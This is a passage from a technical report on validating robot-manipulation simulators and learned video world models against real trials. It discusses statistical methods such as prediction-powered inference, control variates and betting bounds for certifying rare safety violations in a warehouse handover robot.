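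Across the twelve settings, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success (finishing the task without a violation). The three policies ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation and in reality, in both versions of both tasks. But the correlation for the violation rate was 0.09. The table shows the violations in simulation, then in reality, out of 30 runs each.

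| Scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first half of this is too generous. A policy can only score a safe success by finishing the task, so the measure depends heavily on competence. In the simulated tableware runs, where no violations occurred, safe success and task success were the same number. And in the changed cabinet scene, the simulator's ranking by violation rate was exactly backwards. (GR00T N1.6 may have looked safe there because it achieved little: 25 of its 30 real runs ended with neither success nor violation.)

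Some unsafe behaviour did carry over. In both simulation and reality, GR00T N1.6 sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking an object over.

### Could noise explain the low correlation?

Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of a rate, and random error in those estimates moves the measured correlation towards zero, especially when the true rates are close together. *RoboWorld* (2026), a study of a learned video simulator, found that the simulator's correlation with real results rose with the number of trials. So the true correlation could in principle be much stronger than a measured r of 0.09.

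Based on the published counts, I estimate that the chance variation expected with 30 runs accounts for about 7% of the variation in the real violation rates and 14% of the variation in the simulated ones. If the underlying rates were perfectly correlated, this much chance variation would lower the measured r only to about 0.89. The real rates also varied widely, from 0 to 70%.

The objection is stronger for the cabinet alone. There the simulated rates ranged only from 13 to 40%, and chance could account for about two-thirds of their variation. The measured r is 0.02, but even a perfect relationship would probably give an r of only about 0.5, and six settings are too few to distinguish the two.

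Twelve settings is also a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate's r would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.97 for task success. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the settings share policies and scenes. A moderate relationship between simulated and real violation rates is still possible. But a company couldn't have used the simulated rate in place of the real one, because there were 46 violations in 360 simulated runs and 123 in 360 real ones.

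The changed tableware scene contributes most to this difference, with no violations in 90 simulated runs and 53 in 90 real ones, a gap far too large to be chance. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, which may explain some of the gap. A human operator also judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones, and the operator may have been stricter. The simulated test itself may also be at fault, because seven policies made nearly 5,800 attempts at tableware tasks in ManiGuard's main benchmark without a recorded violation. Either the simulated tableware is unusually hard to knock over, or the program fails to detect it when it falls. Having the operator judge simulated videos too, and copying the real layouts into the simulator, could help narrow down the cause.

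The experiment could detect these problems only because the policies were so unsafe. At the warehouse's target rate of 1 violation in 1,000, 360 real runs would probably include none, so no correlation could be calculated.

### Which measure supports which use

| Use of the simulation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure | Many simulated violations happen again when engineers replay them on the real robot | A high correlation of success rates |
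| Comparing two controllers | Correct ranking by violation rate or contact force, for policies of the same kind | Correct ranking by success |
| Showing coverage of conditions | Each change in conditions has a similar effect on violations in both places | Good agreement on average |
| Estimating how often harm occurs | The simulated and real rates agree in each important condition, within a stated uncertainty | Any correlation or ranking |

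ManiGuard supports using simulation to find failures in the cabinet task but not in the tableware task, where the simulator produced no violations.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* offers a useful measure of coverage. It scales each policy's results so that the change that lowers success least counts as 0 and the one that lowers it most counts as 1. In reality, unfamiliar objects lowered success the most, followed by changed layouts, and REALM reproduced that order. But those figures don't cover safety violations. In ManiGuard's cabinet task, changing the scene reduced violations for all three policies in simulation but raised them for two of the three in reality, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have missed that risk.

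None of the studies above shows that a simulator can estimate how often a rare harm occurs, so they do not justify including the company's simulated violation rate in its safety case.

### A validation set for a safety claim

To support the simulated violation rate, the company would need to run paired trials, in simulation and on the real robot, of the exact policy it plans to deploy. Sixty pairs would be far too few to compare violation rates near 1 in 1,000, so the company should compare peak forces, which it can measure in every contact. If the difference between simulated and real peak force had a standard deviation of 12 newtons across pairs, sixty pairs would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 3 newtons.

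Violations come from the most forceful handovers, though, so an average isn't enough. Some pairs should be the handovers with the highest simulated forces, repeated with a dummy. Others should be a random sample from the operating domain, including damp boxes, dim aisles and new employees, to catch failures that the simulator misses, like the toppled tableware. The same sensor limits and scoring program should apply to the simulated and real trials in each pair, and anyone who has to judge a real trial shouldn't know the simulated result.

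The number of trials needed depends on the question. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives three figures: about 100 real trials per condition to measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points, 57 matched pairs to distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points, and several hundred pairs to distinguish two correlations. Most of the studies above used fewer, and the warehouse needs far more precision than 10 points.

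Automation could reduce the human labour that some of the trials require. The robots in *AutoEval* reset their own scenes, and one of them completed about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that pace, a robot could hand boxes to a dummy 2,995 times in less than four days, which would be enough to support the target rate if none of the handovers were a violation. The motors might need breaks, since the ones in that study overheated after about eight hours. A dummy also doesn't grab early or tug, so the result would not cover how real workers behave.

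The set should also include policies that were not used to tune the simulator, preferably including one that moves or grips differently. If the simulator predicts their forces well too, the company has some reason to trust it with the next version. The company should still run a smaller set of pairs after each retraining. If the simulated and real forces differ more than they did for earlier policies, or the simulator tends more towards understating the force, the old validation does not cover the new policy.

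## Testing inside a simulator that is itself learned

Most of the simulators described so far compute motion and force from equations. Others use a trained network for some or all of their predictions, and how many of the earlier checks still work depends on the network's role.

In the mildest case, the simulator is still a physics engine and a network stands in for one component. Engineers call a network that imitates a motor, like the one for the KlaskTron robot, an actuator network. Another method, residual dynamics, lets the engine compute the next state as usual and adds a correction learned from recordings of the real robot:

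next state = physics(state, action) + correction(state, action)

Nearly all the earlier checks apply here. Engineers can test the network on recordings they held back from training, then test the whole simulator. They can also cap the correction so an unfamiliar input can't produce an extreme one. If the correction keeps hitting the cap during contact, the engine's contact physics probably needs improvement.

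Learned rendering changes what the policy sees, while the physics engine still computes the forces. Engineers film a real aisle, and software fits a model to the footage that can draw the aisle from new angles. The model is often a cloud of coloured blobs called Gaussians. *Real-is-Sim* (2025) describes a Gaussian-based simulator that is continually corrected to match the real scene while the robot works, so the policy always acts through the simulator. Offline tests differ only in lacking this correction, so physical errors that it would remove build up. Good results with the correction switched on therefore don't validate the offline tests.

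A full world model uses a network instead of a physics engine. The network takes recent camera images or the robot's state, together with the policy's next actions, and predicts what follows. The learned simulators of walking robots that almost never predicted a fall were full world models. Most newer ones generate video.

### How a policy gets its score

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, set out a procedure that most studies follow in some form:

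1. Engineers record real runs of the policy and note which ones succeeded.
2. They train the world model on some recordings and hold back the rest.
3. They show the policy the first image of a held-back run. The policy chooses its next few actions, the world model generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those images. The loop continues until the task ends.
4. A person or another network judges the generated video, and engineers compare the verdict with the real outcome.

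A learned simulator needs a new way to judge whether a run succeeded. A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the box reached the worker's hands. In the experiments of *RoboScape* (2025), the conventional simulator returned the success result directly, but people had to judge the world model's runs. *WorldGym* uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge its runs.

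Ma and colleagues had people score generated runs from 0 to 3, then trained a vision-language model to do the same. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as the people 87.8% of the time. That level of agreement may be enough to tell a policy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 70%. But a scoring model that wrongly reports a violation in 1 handover out of 100 would add 10 per 1,000 to the measured violation rate, which has to stay below 1 per 1,000.

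Checking a judge to that standard takes a lot of data. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a check on 48 real episodes that people had labelled. Even with a perfect result, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Comparisons with real trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports one of the largest tests. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings, used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The tests in familiar conditions used 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the result. The video model ranked the policies accurately but predicted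 lower success rates than the robot achieved in the real trials.

The team then used an image editor to change the starting scenes, rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory, and ran five of the policies in both versions. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is weaker evidence than it looks because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach that value about 7% of the time.

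The safety test is closer to the warehouse's problem. The team generated scenes that each contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and ran the policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team staged both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They discovered the first problem without putting a real hand at risk, which is a strong argument for using a world model to find failures. However, Choromanski and colleagues give only examples. They do not report what share of the predicted hazards turned out to be real, or how many real hazards the video model missed.

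Other projects report higher correlations for task success. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) report the highest, followed by *ProWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026).

| Study | Comparison | Correlation (r) with real success |
|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | 8 policies and 4,188 generated runs, against a leaderboard based on real trials | 0.989 |
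| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, each in the same 90 sessions | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies on 4 tasks, in batches of 20 scenes | 0.885, averaged over tasks |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy | 0.877 |

These figures are comparable to those for the best physics simulators, but some of the tests were easier than others. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to generated images. A sequence recorded on the real robot can also reveal the outcome, since a robot that drops something often reaches for it again.

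A high correlation for one world model is also weak evidence about another. On *ProWorld*'s 12 pairs, an earlier model called Ctrl-World had a correlation of only 0.33. All five correlations concern success, and a world model that tracks success well could still barely track violations, as happened with a physics simulator in ManiGuard.

### What goes wrong in generated video

World models sometimes create or delete objects. Physics engines may move a box wrongly, but they don't normally make one appear or vanish. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles a different one. In the videos that *ProWorld* compares, objects had vanished after roughly 20 seconds. If a box disappears halfway through a simulated handover, the run can't count as safe or unsafe, and the company would have to report how many runs it discarded.

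Force is a deeper problem because video does not record it. The box described earlier compresses by 1 millimetre for every 20 newtons, so a safe push of 130 newtons and a violation of 150 differ by 1 millimetre of compression. That is less than half a pixel in an image 640 pixels wide that covers 1.5 metres. At 0.3 metres per second, the force climbs from zero to 140 newtons in about 23 milliseconds, but a camera that records 30 images a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, so the peak can fall between two frames. *Physical Canvas* adds touch to vision, which is an improvement, but it still uses success rates to compare its simulation with reality.

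World models also tend to overestimate the success of actions that rarely appear in their training data. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case where a robot failed to lift a milk carton but the world model generated a clean, physically plausible lift, probably because most of its training examples were successes. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in two world models than on the real robot, though it used only five real runs per policy and task. *GroundedDream* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as its reference, reports that world models overestimate weak policies the most, which makes good and bad policies look more alike.

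The company can't fix this by subtracting a constant, because DeepMind's success rates were too low. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that a comparison model underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, again relative to a conventional simulator.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, mainly against a conventional simulator, on how policies fail as well as how often. The model that tracked success best had a correlation of 0.597 for success but only 0.052 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Rerunning the conventional simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

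They also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply, and the seven world models understated the difference in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The 95.2% exaggerates the bias somewhat, because a model that guessed at random would also understate most differences in pairs chosen for their large differences. Even so, a company trying to find the angle at which its robot's grip fails would get little help from any of the seven models.

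Errors also grow over a long run, because each generated segment becomes the input for the next. Ma and colleagues tested models over 40 seconds and found that general-purpose video generators often started plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects changed identity. Their complete episodes consist of 20 to 30 segments. If each segment had a 2% chance of an error that changed the outcome, about 40% of 25-segment runs would have the wrong outcome. A handover that takes a few seconds is less affected than a task that lasts a minute.

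### Checks that lose their meaning

Much of V&V 40 assumes that a simulator is a program solving equations someone wrote down. A world model has no such equations, so several of the standard's credibility factors don't apply to it.

| Check | What remains of it in a world model |
|---|---|
| Numerical code verification | No equations, so no exact solutions; engineers can only confirm that the software runs the network as trained |
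| Discretization and solver error | No time step that approaches a true solution; extra computation per frame brings the result closer to the network's own prediction, which may be wrong |
| Model form | No rigid-box assumption to question, and no list of what the model leaves out |
| Model inputs | No settings for friction, mass or delay; engineers can edit the first image but can't make the box 2 kilograms heavier |
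| Output comparison | Still possible for anything a camera can see |
| Relevance to the context of use | Still necessary, but nobody has an agreed measure of how far one video is from another |

The nuclear process has the same problem. Engineers can't double the arm's flexibility in a learned simulator to see whether it matters, so they can't test their ranking of phenomena. They also lose the conservation laws, which guarantee that a physics engine treats new situations like old ones in at least some respects.

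The simulator's credibility then depends almost entirely on comparison with reality, which covers only the conditions that someone tested. Image quality is a poor substitute for that comparison. Ma and colleagues point out that a completely static video scores well on measures of stable appearance even though it does not respond to any action. They did find that visual fidelity went with better agreement between generated and real runs, but part of that relationship comes from their 0-to-3 score, which depends on how good the video looks as well as on whether the outcomes are correct.

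### When policy and simulator share their data

A company may well train its policy and its world model on the same recordings because it has no others. Suppose it uses 10,000 handovers by experienced staff, none of whom let go of the box early. The policy never learns how to respond to a dropped box, and the simulated test doesn't reveal this because the world model hasn't learned that a box can drop. Every simulated worker holds on, and the policy passes. A world model trained on separate recordings might have included some drops and exposed the problem.

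Holding back some recordings doesn't solve this, because the held-back handovers have the same gap. In DeepMind's tests under familiar conditions, the scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the video model, so the tests with edited scenes are more informative. NAMAC had a related problem because one program supplied both its training data and its test.

Retraining a policy can make a world model less reliable for testing it. *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that a world model's accuracy is assured only on average, over data from the policy that collected them. A new policy that behaves differently can reach situations those data don't cover. The paper constructs an example in which the action that looks best in the world model leads to a region of the real environment where every action incurs a penalty. Training a policy inside a world model favours actions that score well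 because of such errors, as training in a physics engine does, but no physical law limits the size of a world model's errors.

The company should therefore track which recordings trained each network. Ideally, the test data would come from different workers, aisles and policies than either training set.

### Failure data, coverage and uncertainty

NASA's guidance on AI calls for including abnormal conditions in a network's training data, and some evidence suggests this works. Adding recordings of failures to *ProWorld*'s training data raised its correlation with real success only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the effect on weak policies was larger. According to the fitted lines, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 26% without the failure data and 19% with it. In *DreamTrue* (2026), extra training on the outcomes of alternative actions cut the average error in success rates,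 measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

More varied training data also helps, up to a point. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), two world models learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations, each with its own 1,000 additional runs that included failures and were not filtered. The model whose additional runs came from a policy with more varied behaviour predicted held-back episodes better on both tasks. But *PlayWorld* reports its worst results with recordings of people playing freely with the robot's objects, possibly because people move so differently from the policies under test.

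Training a world model on failures improves it, but testing it requires failures it hasn't seen. The warehouse company could stage 30 early grabs and drops with a dummy and exclude all failures of that kind from the training data. If the world model reproduced 27 of the 30, it could still miss up to about 24% of such failures, at 95% confidence.

A second substitute is to check the training data directly. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a method called CURE that uses importance weights, which compare how often the new policy takes an action with how often the data contain it. Suppose the company has 10,000 recorded handovers, and the robot gripped the box by its top edge in 1% of them. The retrained policy does so 60% of the time. Each top-edge recording then gets a weight of 60, and each of the others about 0.4. A standard formula gives the number of equally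 weighted recordings that would be as informative:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) ≈ 277

For the new policy, 10,000 recordings are worth fewer than 300. The calculation needs no real trials and doesn't depend on the world model being accurate, so the company could run it after every retraining. It misses differences that nobody recorded, such as whether the boxes were damp.

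The third approach is to have the world model estimate its own uncertainty. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents C3, a method that marks the uncertain regions of each generated image. In one example, a carrot appeared out of nowhere in the robot's gripper, and C3 marked the region as highly uncertain. The method aims for calibration, where predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But engineers can check calibration only on data they have, and *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* warns that generative models can be confident far from their training data. It seems safer to use the coverage check to decide whether a policy may be tested in the world model, and the uncertainty map to throw out individual runs.

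### Errors that experiments can remove

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* that whether more real data fixes these problems depends on the kind of error and on how the data are generated. They study simulators fitted to past records in which the people who chose the actions responded to factors that were not recorded.

Suppose one worker in five is in a hurry. Hurried workers tug at the box in 20% of handovers and calm ones in 2%, whatever the arm's speed. A supervisor who can see which workers are hurried runs the arm slowly for 80% of them and for 20% of the calm ones, but nobody records who was hurried. In the records, workers tug in 11% of slow handovers and 3% of fast ones. A simulator fitted to these records would predict tugs in 3% of handovers for a policy that always runs the arm fast, but the real rate would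 be 5.6%.

Another year of the same records would give the same wrong answer. If the company instead sets the speed by tossing a coin, mood no longer influences speed, and both speeds show a rate near 5.6%. (A world model that sees the worker's posture might pick up some of the hurry by itself.)

Parikh and colleagues bound the total effect of a simulator's errors on a policy's expected reward V:

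| V_real − V_sim | ≤ 2T ε_r + 2γ R T² ε_p

Here ε_r is the largest error in the predicted one-step reward, ε_p is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and R is the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and T = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Because the second term contains T squared, doubling T roughly quadruples the worst-case effect of errors in predicting the next state.

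Each ε has two parts. One comes from the difference between the past records and the new use, as with the hurried workers, and randomized trials can remove it wherever they take place. The other comes from the model itself, and Parikh and colleagues say further interaction with the real world cannot reduce it. A video model that leaves out force has this kind of error. The error is irreducible only while the company keeps the same model, since real trials can reveal it and the company can then build a better one. Parikh and colleagues also include noise from limited training data in this part, although more data would normally reduce it.

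Ordinary operation also can't reveal a simulator's errors about actions the policy never takes. Parikh and colleagues illustrate this with vans that offer HIV tests. If the simulator ranks a district low, no van goes there, and nobody finds out whether the ranking was wrong. Likewise, if the warehouse policy never offers a box above shoulder height, years of operation provide no data on such handovers. The simulator's errors about them are harmless until a retrained policy starts offering boxes at that height.

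They recommend using the simulator to decide where to experiment, prioritising situations where an error would most change the policy's result, which aren't always the most uncertain ones. The company may be very unsure how workers react to a blue box instead of a brown one, but if the colour hardly affects the force, it would learn more from trials of tugging. The proofs assume a finite list of states, and the two case studies are about HIV tests and vending machines, so the formulas can't be assumed to apply directly to a robot arm.

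## Combining many simulated runs with few real trials

Even without its simulator, the warehouse company knows something about the violation rate, because its staff carried out 300 real handovers and measured no violation. The arithmetic behind Wilks' formula applies here too. With 95% confidence, n handovers without a violation rule out every rate p at which such a record would have less than a 5% chance. This leaves

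p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 handovers the bound is 0.99%, roughly ten times the target of 0.1%. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 handovers without a violation.

Most robot teams have far less real data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and 60 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 4.9%. The company wants to make up the difference with its 100,000 simulated handovers. Statisticians have good methods for combining a large simulated data set with a small real one. These methods work well for averages, such as the typical contact force, but help very little with a harm so rare that it has never occurred in the real trials.

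### Planning the real trials

A plan that allows no violations is harsh on a good robot, since even one with the simulator's rate of 0.2 per 1,000 would often fail it. Allowing for a violation or two takes more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives the numbers for a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence: 45 runs with no failure, 77 with one and 105 with two. The same calculation for the warehouse's target, at 95% confidence, gives these plans:

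| Violations allowed | Real handovers needed | Chance that a robot with a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% |

The company has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 handovers but extends the test to 4,742 whenever it sees one violation, a robot that violates the limit in exactly 1 of 1,000 handovers passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance to pass.

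The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, operators or continuous operation can make them correlated. The company's 300 handovers went to only 12 workers, 25 each. A rule of thumb from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1)r, where r is the correlation between handovers to the same person. If r is only 0.1, the 300 handovers are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.99% to about 3.3%. Adding handovers to 100 new workers would therefore lower the bound more than adding 100 handovers to the same 12.

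### Correcting the simulator's bias

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for adding cheap predictions to scarce measurements. As *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) explains, a model predicts the expensive data from the cheap data. A small set of real measurements then corrects the predictions. For a robot, the simulated runs are the predictions, and paired trials provide the correction:

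estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose the company wants to know the average peak force. The average over 100,000 simulated handovers is 62 newtons, and in 300 paired trials the real force is 4 newtons higher on average, so the estimate is 66. The simulated average is very precise, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. If the standard deviation is 20 newtons for the real forces and 12 for the differences between real and simulated forces, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 newtons, compared with 2.3 from the real trials alone. Even a large simulator bias doesn't widen this margin if the bias is about the same in every trial.

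The method of control variates is closely related. It multiplies the simulated results by a factor before using them, so that a weak simulator gets little weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much this reduces the variance with the best possible factor:

variance with simulation ÷ variance without it = 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

Here n is the number of paired trials, k is the number of extra simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of individual trials. When k is very large, the ratio is simply 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which makes 300 pairs as informative as about 1,580 real trials. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, and one of 0.3 leaves 91%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule as a saving in sample size of roughly ρ², and found noticeable departures from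 its formulas with fewer than 20 real measurements. (ManiGuard's correlations compare whole settings, not individual trials, so they don't belong in this formula.)

Both methods need the extra simulated handovers to have the same mix of conditions as the paired ones. If tugging is rarer in the extra runs than in the warehouse, the paired trials can't correct the simulated average.

### Savings on real robots

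*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (October 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that applies prediction-powered inference to tests of a robot arm. The experimenters gave each attempt to pick up and place an object a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. Up to 2,100 more simulated objects came from a public library. They then compared SureSim's intervals, which used 60 pairs of real and simulated results, with intervals from real trials alone.

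| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.70 | 0.25 | More than 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | More than 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | None |

By the 1 − ρ² rule, a correlation of 0.70 should save about half the real trials. SureSim saved about a quarter, probably because its intervals hold for small samples and for any distribution of scores, and that guarantee requires more real trials. The guarantee seems worth the extra trials, because in tests on artificial data, where the experimenters knew the true average, control-variate intervals of the kind used in *Sim2Val* missed that average too often as the number of simulated runs grew.

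The last row matters most for the warehouse. With the hardest starting position removed, the policy almost always succeeded, so the simulator had little variation to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores had about twice the variance of the real scores alone, so adding simulation only added noise. Results would vary far less still for a robot that hands over 999 of 1,000 boxes without a violation.

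SureSim also had to assume that the library objects were like the real ones. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 on the simulated copies of real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the combined estimate is too low by about 0.05.

Luo and colleagues found a similarly wide range of savings. For a self-driving car at intersections, they had 138 paired recordings and 781 extra simulated ones, and the real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9. Using simulation cut the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. For a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07 over 200 pairs, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error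 and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the 50 pairs used for training could not also count towards the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%. *X4Val* (2026), a follow-up, rotates which trials train the network so that every real trial also counts towards the estimate.

The walking robot is the closer match for the warehouse arm, whose policy was also trained in simulation. Even with a precise average distance, you can't tell how often a car hits something. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance but not rare, severe outcomes.

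### Betting against a failure rate

A newer method needs no paired trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) used simulators to bet on real outcomes, which improved a single best estimate of real performance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extended the method to intervals with a guarantee.

Imagine a gambler who wants to disprove a violation rate μ of, say, 0.1%. The gambler starts with 1 euro and bets before each real handover, at odds that would be fair if μ were the true rate. After each handover,

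new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ))

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. When the gambler does reach 20, the company can therefore reject μ with 95% confidence. The simulators only help to choose λ. A bad simulator loses bets and leaves the interval wide, but it can't make the guarantee false. The company may also look at the result after every handover and stop whenever it likes, which removes the problem of the extended test.

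Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of comparable methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. But the intervals were also narrower in replays of two earlier robot tests, where the "simulators" were invented probability distributions with no model of the robot. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the method's betting strategy rather than from information about the robot.

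Betting can't improve the bound for a record without violations. The largest stake the rules allow multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 / (1 − μ) after each handover without a violation. For a rate μ of 0.1%, reaching 20 euros then takes 2,995 handovers, the same as before. Even a perfect simulator couldn't help the gambler find a better bet for such a record, and with this bet a single violation would wipe out the gambler's money.

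### Violations that the simulation misses

There is a simple reason why no clever use of the simulated runs gets around this. Suppose the company runs a paired simulation of each real handover. Every real violation either appears in the simulated handover too, or the simulation misses it. So

real violation rate ≤ simulated violation rate + rate of missed violations

The 100,000 simulated handovers show that the first term is below about 0.03%. Only paired trials can bound the second. The company's 300 real handovers included no violations, so there were none for the simulator to miss. By the formula for failure-free trials, the second term is therefore at most 0.99%. The total is 1.02%, slightly worse than the 0.99% bound from the real trials alone. The confidence is also lower, since either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong. A million more simulated runs would reduce only the first term,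 which is already small.

Careless use of prediction-powered inference can hide this problem. For violations, the difference between a real and a simulated result is 1 for a missed violation, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. In 300 pairs, the differences are probably all 0. The textbook formula calculates the correction's uncertainty from the spread of these differences, so it would give zero. The company would report a violation rate of 0.2 per 1,000, give or take 0.1, and appear to have met its target. Yet if the simulator missed violations at a rate of 5 per 1,000, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no missed violations in 300 pairs. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports "severe undercoverage" in a test of a related method on rare events, meaning that the intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence level.

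The company also cannot support the argument by showing a high correlation between real and simulated violations. At a rate of 1 violation per 1,000 handovers, it would need about 20,000 real handovers to collect even 20 violations and measure the correlation, and it could have answered the question from the real handovers alone well before then.

Simulation can miss many failures in designs that were selected for doing well in it. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI models designed robots in simulation, and the robots then had to cross a real course. Of the Opus 5.5 designs that passed in simulation, only 67% crossed the real course. After the model redesigned the failures once, using feedback from the real attempts, 83% did.

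### What would lower the bound

The most direct remedy is to run more real trials. At one handover a minute, the 2,695 trials the company still lacks would take about 45 hours of robot time. That is a modest burden compared with an injury, but the trials need many different workers, and the supervised pilot would have to come first.

The company could also assume a limit on the simulator's error. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate failure bounds from simulated runs alone. Their basic bounds require the simulator to match reality exactly, but they also show how to widen the bounds for an assumed amount of mismatch. If the company assumed that the real violation rate is at most 0.05 percentage points above the simulated rate, its bound would be 0.08%, which meets the target. It would still have to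 justify that assumption, which is most of what the safety case has to prove.

Paired trials provide some evidence for such an assumption, because each one gives the simulator's error in newtons. Suppose the 300 errors fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 newtons. An average handover peaks at 66 newtons, so a violation would need an extra 74, which is more than six standard deviations and practically never happens on a bell curve. But suppose that in one handover out of 500, the worker tugs in a way that the simulator leaves out, adding 100 newtons. Most of those handovers would be violations, and the violation rate would be nearly twice the target. There is a 55% chance that the 300 pairs would contain no such tug, in which case their errors would fit the bell curve just as well.

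Any assumption about large errors must therefore be based on knowledge of what could cause them. The gap functions of Sangeerth and colleagues rely on such an assumption, which fails when the robot makes physical contact.

A physical limit is more convincing. The earlier spring formula gives a peak force of 400 newtons for each metre per second of contact speed, for a box with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and a moving mass of 8 kilograms. If a conventional safety controller caps the arm at 0.3 metres per second and stops the motors from pushing after contact, the force on a worker who is standing still can't exceed about 120 newtons. This argument requires measurements of the mass and the boxes, and evidence that the safety controller is reliable, but not the simulator or any knowledge of the policy.

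It also doesn't cover everyone. A worker who moves towards the arm at 0.2 metres per second raises the contact speed to 0.5 and the force to 200 newtons. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) works out the arithmetic of such partial proofs for software. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers everything except a share w of the cases, then

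total failure rate = w × failure rate within the remaining cases

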